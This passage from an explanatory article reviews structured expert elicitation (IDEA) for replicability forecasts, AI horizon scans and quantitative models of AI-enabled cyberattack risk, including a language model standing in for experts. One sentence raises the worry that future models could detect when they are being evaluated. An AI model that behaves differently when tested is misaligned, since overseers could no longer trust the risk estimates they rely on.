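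In the first phase, 550 registered users assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data, reports that the total eventually reached 4,000 claims, plus 25 in a pilot, and that the researchers used 38 methods to combine judgments into group forecasts.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the pilot, in which 25 people, mostly psychologists, met for two days in Rotterdam in 2019. In five groups of five, they judged 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Their average forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Between rounds, 254 individual judgements improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Participants' first-round Brier scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25, on a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1, with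 lower scores being better. The average score fell by 0.03 between rounds.

Fraser and colleagues advise caution about the 84% figure because the replication results were already public and the participants knew the field unusually well. Wintle and colleagues excluded ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked anyone who was confident of an answer to stay out of the discussion of that claim, but people may still have half-remembered some results. Like the earlier studies, this one had no control group, so its improvement between rounds has the same possible explanations.

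### A harder test on COVID-19 research

In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) used 100 claims that had no replication results yet. The claims came from preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and 29 replications later produced enough data to be informative. The researchers compared 88 beginners, nearly all undergraduates, with 98 more experienced participants, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers. The experienced participants knew much more about statistics and research methods, but few people in either group were specialists in the claims' topics, such as COVID-19 humour in Italy.

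Experienced participants were no more accurate than beginners, although the researchers had expected them to be. Average accuracy after discussion was 0.58 for beginners and 0.57 for experienced participants, on a measure on which always answering 50% scores 0.50. Beginners classified 69% of claims correctly and experienced participants 61%.

The correlation between forecasts of whether claims would replicate and the actual outcomes was only 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants. With 29 claims, neither is distinguishable from zero. Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both groups had some ability to do better than chance, which is generous because a person who predicted that every claim would replicate would have been right for 19 of the 29, or 66%.

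Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy either. The experienced groups classified 69% of claims correctly before discussion and 64% after, while the beginners' groups rose from 59% to 66%. Beginners changed their estimates more and became more confident, giving narrower ranges than the experienced participants in Round 2. When a team uses IDEA with newcomers to a field, their growing confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right.

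### What 37 replications can show

The main SCORE results appeared in 2026. Mody and colleagues (2026) compared the two human teams in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. Both teams had forecast the replicability of 3,000 claims, but only 37 claims had independent replications suitable for testing the forecasts.

One of their measures is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC measures only how well the forecasts rank the claims, a forecaster whose probabilities are all far too high can still score well.

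| Team | Median AUC (range) | Median classification accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 68% (59% to 78%) |
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 73% (68% to 76%) |

The ranges appear to reflect the different ways each team calculated its forecasts. The Center for Open Science's press release *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) instead gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. Those are the best results in the two ranges, but the release apparently swapped the teams. The medians are a fairer guide because a team forecasting unknown outcomes can't choose its best method afterwards.

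With 37 claims, 68% and 73% correspond to about 25 and 27 correct answers. A 95% confidence interval around 25 out of 37 runs from roughly 51% to 80%, so the test can't show which team was more accurate. The AUC is stronger evidence that the forecasts are informative. If about half the claims replicated, the interval around 0.76 would run from roughly 0.60 to 0.92, which excludes the 0.5 expected from guessing but is consistent with anything from modest to excellent forecasting. The sample is also far too small to show which of the 38 combining methods is best.

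These results give no reason to think that IDEA is more accurate than a prediction market. Fraser and colleagues report that surveys and markets in earlier projects classified between 61% and 86% of claims correctly. Both SCORE teams' results fall within that range. But IDEA can work with a handful of people per claim, while a market needs many traders. IDEA also records why people think a study will fail. In the first phase alone, repliCATS participants wrote more than 46,000 justifications, which could help a researcher decide what to test next.

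### Automated forecasts

SCORE's three automated systems did worse than the people. Their developers had designed them to predict the human judgements. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched those judgements modestly well but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Newer systems have since narrowed the gap. In 2025, the Center for Open Science, the non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, launched a public competition. Entrants received a claim's text, details of the article and key statistics such as the p-value, along with hundreds of past replication results for training. In the first results, reported in the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), ten teams forecast 132 SCORE claims. None beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 on the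 0-to-1 version of the Brier score.

For the second round, the organisers released those 132 outcomes as extra training data. The Center for Open Science reported that all 15 teams then beat 0.25 on 130 new claims, though this counts only each team's best entry. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the two rounds, reports a median AUC of 0.53 in the first and 0.66 in the second. The second figure is below the human teams' 0.76, but the claims were different and the human figure is very uncertain. The preprint also describes the top models as performing as well as or better than earlier efforts, depending on which claims are compared.

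The final round, in 2026, used 41 claims from research on health behaviour instead of SCORE claims, and only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The models could still rank claims, since 61% of those they rated in the top fifth replicated, compared with 29% of those in the bottom fifth. But their highest probabilities were much too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, while the rate in this round was 46%. It also warns against concluding much from so few claims.

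The organisers want Brier scores consistently below 0.20 before they consider automated forecasts a workable way to evaluate research. But a repliCATS group spends about half an hour on each claim, so a model that matched the group's accuracy would be the better choice for screening thousands of papers.

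## How is it used on technology and AI questions that cannot be checked soon?

Most teams use IDEA to fill gaps in data that someone could collect with enough time and money. The bii4africa dataset, published in 2024, is a large example. Wildlife surveys are sparse in sub-Saharan Africa, so about 200 experts used a modified Delphi process to estimate how much of each group of plants and animals survives under different land uses, from protected areas to cities. A score of 0 means none are left, and 1 means the population is as large as in an intact landscape. Users can compare the scores with field counts where they exist. The rest are harder to check because in most places nobody counted the animals before people changed the land.

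Questions about new technology concern events that haven't happened yet, some of which never will happen. Researchers have used IDEA on these questions to choose which issues deserve attention and to quantify particular risks.

### Horizon scans

A horizon scan is a search for developments that could become important but that few people are watching. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) asked 38 participants to propose issues that were new, plausible and likely to have a large impact. The participants proposed 83 issues and privately scored each out of 1,000 for likelihood, impact and novelty combined. They discussed the top 41 at a workshop and scored them again, which left a final list of 20.

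*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) applied the same design to military uses of AI that enhance human performance. Its 33 participants, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, scored 62 issues from 0 to 1,000, without ties. The team then standardised each person's scores, so that someone who scored everything between 600 and 700 counted as much as someone who used the whole scale. The resulting shortlist had 20 issues according to one part of the article and 12 according to another. At least two "cynics" researched each shortlisted issue before 20 of the participants met in Boston in June 2022 to discuss and rescore the shortlist.

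Neither team ranked its final list, because small differences in score would have suggested a precision that the method lacks. They grouped the issues by when they expected them to matter most. The 12 in the AI scan were:

- **Within five years:** AI that helps commanders make decisions, training for people who work with AI, and the effect of brain-controlled artificial limbs on a person's identity.
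- **In five to ten years:** AI in military recruitment and selection, pressure on soldiers to accept enhancements, AI in war games, the protection of civilians when algorithms help choose targets, and brain enhancement before and after deployment.
- **After ten years:** brain implants that can be hacked, the harm of removing enhanced senses when a soldier leaves the forces, AI that monitors and alters brain activity, and responsibility for decisions made by people whose brains are linked.

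A score of 800 in such a scan doesn't mean an 80% chance, because an almost certain but familiar development may score lower than an unlikely one that nobody has heard of. No later event could show that 800 was the right score. Yet both articles support their method with evidence that IDEA outperforms other ways of forecasting. That evidence comes from questions with definite answers, such as those in the geopolitical tournament, and doesn't apply to judgements of importance. Both articles also cite a review of an older Delphi study on health care, which found that the study got 14 of 18 issues right. That study is closer to what a scan does, but counting the correct issues on a panel's list doesn't show which issues the panel missed.

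Repeating a scan gives some idea of how much the results depend on the panel. Kemp and colleagues report that their issues differed substantially from those in a 2017 scan of the same field. But half the participants were new, the definition of bioengineering was broader, and the science had moved on, so the comparison can't separate the panel's influence from real change. Delay is also a problem, as the AI scan appeared in December 2025, when well over half of its "within five years" period had passed.

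### Building a model of AI risk

AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as how hard a hacking task it can solve, without estimating how much harm would follow. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use IDEA to link a model's capabilities to the harm that would follow. All work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

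The researchers start with a scenario, such as a criminal group extorting a ransom from a small company, and divide the risk into four factors: how many groups try, how often each group tries in a year, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attempt causes. They split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into the network and running malicious code. They then estimate each factor without AI, using incident reports and past cases, and have a specialist review the figures. To test this review, they falsified three of twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer disputed all three, which suggests that a specialist who has been warned can catch gross errors.

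The experts see the whole risk model and a set of test tasks ordered by difficulty. For each factor, they estimate the value at about five difficulty levels, assuming that the task at that level is the hardest an AI could reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten) and that criminals had full access to that AI. They use the four-step format and write down their reasons.

Between rounds, the team summarises the answers by their medians and directs the discussion towards the largest disagreements. Experts then give their Round 2 estimates. Murray and colleagues chose medians so that one extreme answer would not distort the summary, as happened with the mean for the starfish on Rib Reef. The risk of distortion is greater here because neither the number of attacks nor the damage from each has an obvious upper limit.

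To combine the second-round answers, the team fits a probability distribution to each one and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the total harm. Suppose one draw has 100 groups each making 10 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. If AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate, the damage would rise to $200 million. Errors also multiply, so an expert who was 50% too high on all four factors would overstate the total about fivefold.

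This procedure amounts to an equal-weight linear pool of the experts' views of total harm, so it preserves their disagreements. But the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about averages, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the result probably understates the risk from rare, very destructive attacks.

### What the expert panels said

Earlier in 2025, the SaferAI team had tried the approach on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group would be to create and deploy malware successfully with an AI's help, if its chance without the AI was 25%. The experts gave estimates for tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest puzzles. Of 20 people invited, seven completed the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding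 the question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

The published answers include 29 pairs of first and second estimates. Experts changed their estimates in 19 pairs, but the median change across all 29 was only one percentage point. The largest change, from 75% to 30%, was on the easiest task. The experts worked in two separate groups. For the three hardest tasks, the table shows the average answers of three people in Group A and two in Group B.

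| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 123 minutes | 40%, 39% | 30%, 30% |
| 244 minutes | 52%, 58% | 34%, 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70%, 72% | 38%, 38% |

Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real attacks are messier than contest puzzles. On the 244-minute task, one member of Group A moved from 40% to 55%, closer to the rest of the group, and the gap between the two groups widened. If the researchers had run only Group B, they would have reported 38% for the hardest task, with both experts in full agreement. Five people are too few to show how often panels split like this, but the result is a good reason not to take agreement within one panel as a sign of accuracy.

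The fullest application so far is in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which covers nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. With ten factors at five levels each, they faced up to 50 questions, well above the practical guide's limit of 20 to 30 for one group. Some of their answers showed signs of strain. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

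The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the AI became more capable. Part of the difference may arise because a probability can't exceed 100%. Some experts whose answers were far from the group's gave suitably wide ranges, while others were as confident as everyone else. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

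A minority of very high values still pulled the panel's final mean estimate of total harm above the middle half of its distribution.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They ran only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the answers in early trials. With no human panel and no discussion, the procedure kept mainly IDEA's way of asking for ranges.

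On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth. The five simulated specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because they were all the same model.

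In two scenarios, the model's answers implied that the AI systems of 2025 would reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's reasoning that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values. The narrower ranges are an artefact, and they make both the dollar figures and the comparisons between scenarios doubtful. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help set priorities.

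*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and some of the SaferAI researchers co-wrote it. It raises the further objection that using AI systems to estimate the danger of similar systems is circular, especially if future models can tell when someone is evaluating them. The paper doesn't rule the practice out, because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity.

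### Estimates without outcomes

Researchers can't score most of these estimates. Jackson and colleagues note that the modeled catastrophes have not happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the models' purpose. Ordinary cybercrime is easier to study, but victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely report their failures.

Parts of a model can still be tested. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. Their ransomware model also predicts that the average criminal group will carry out far more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The rise should be large enough for security firms to notice, so its absence would count against the model. If the rise did occur, its cause would be uncertain, because AI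 and criminal practice are changing at the same time.

Calibration questions are also hard to find because so few outcomes are known. The SaferAI team gives its experts practice exercises but weights all the experts' judgments equally. Results from uplift studies could serve as calibration questions in some fields, but the studies are expensive, and nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage.

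The estimates are also hard to check because the questions are conditional. An estimate for "an AI whose hardest solvable task is X" applies exactly only if such an AI appears, and real models don't solve tasks in a neat order of difficulty. Even if one did appear, researchers would need to know how many attacks would have succeeded without it. Jackson and colleagues expect this to become harder to determine as criminals use AI routinely.

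On the other hand, asking about a level of capability is a sensible response to the speed of AI progress. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by autumn 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. A panel can take a month or more over one scenario, so an estimate tied to "current AI" could be out of date before the second round. An estimate tied to a task doesn't go out of date when models improve, but the rest of the scenario still does, because defenders adapt and criminals change their methods. Some ransomware gangs, for example, have stopped locking files and now only steal them. The cyber models also include little about how defenders would respond to AI.

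Supporters of the approach argue that it is useful even if nobody can yet show that the numbers are right, because written reasons and separate estimates let critics find the exact step they dispute. The pilot supports this, since it traced a gap of more than 30 percentage points to one question, whether contest puzzles resemble real attacks. Murray and colleagues drew a useful conclusion that doesn't depend on either group's figure being correct: building more puzzles of the same kind would not help, and researchers should measure real attack steps more directly.

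Jackson and colleagues add that two models may produce different estimates of annual damage but still show the same defence reducing it most. Matching results are reassuring only if the models don't share a mistake. For example, most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

An analyst can also revise the estimates as evidence arrives by changing one step and rerunning the simulation. But new expert estimates require another round of work from people who are hard to recruit, and participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.
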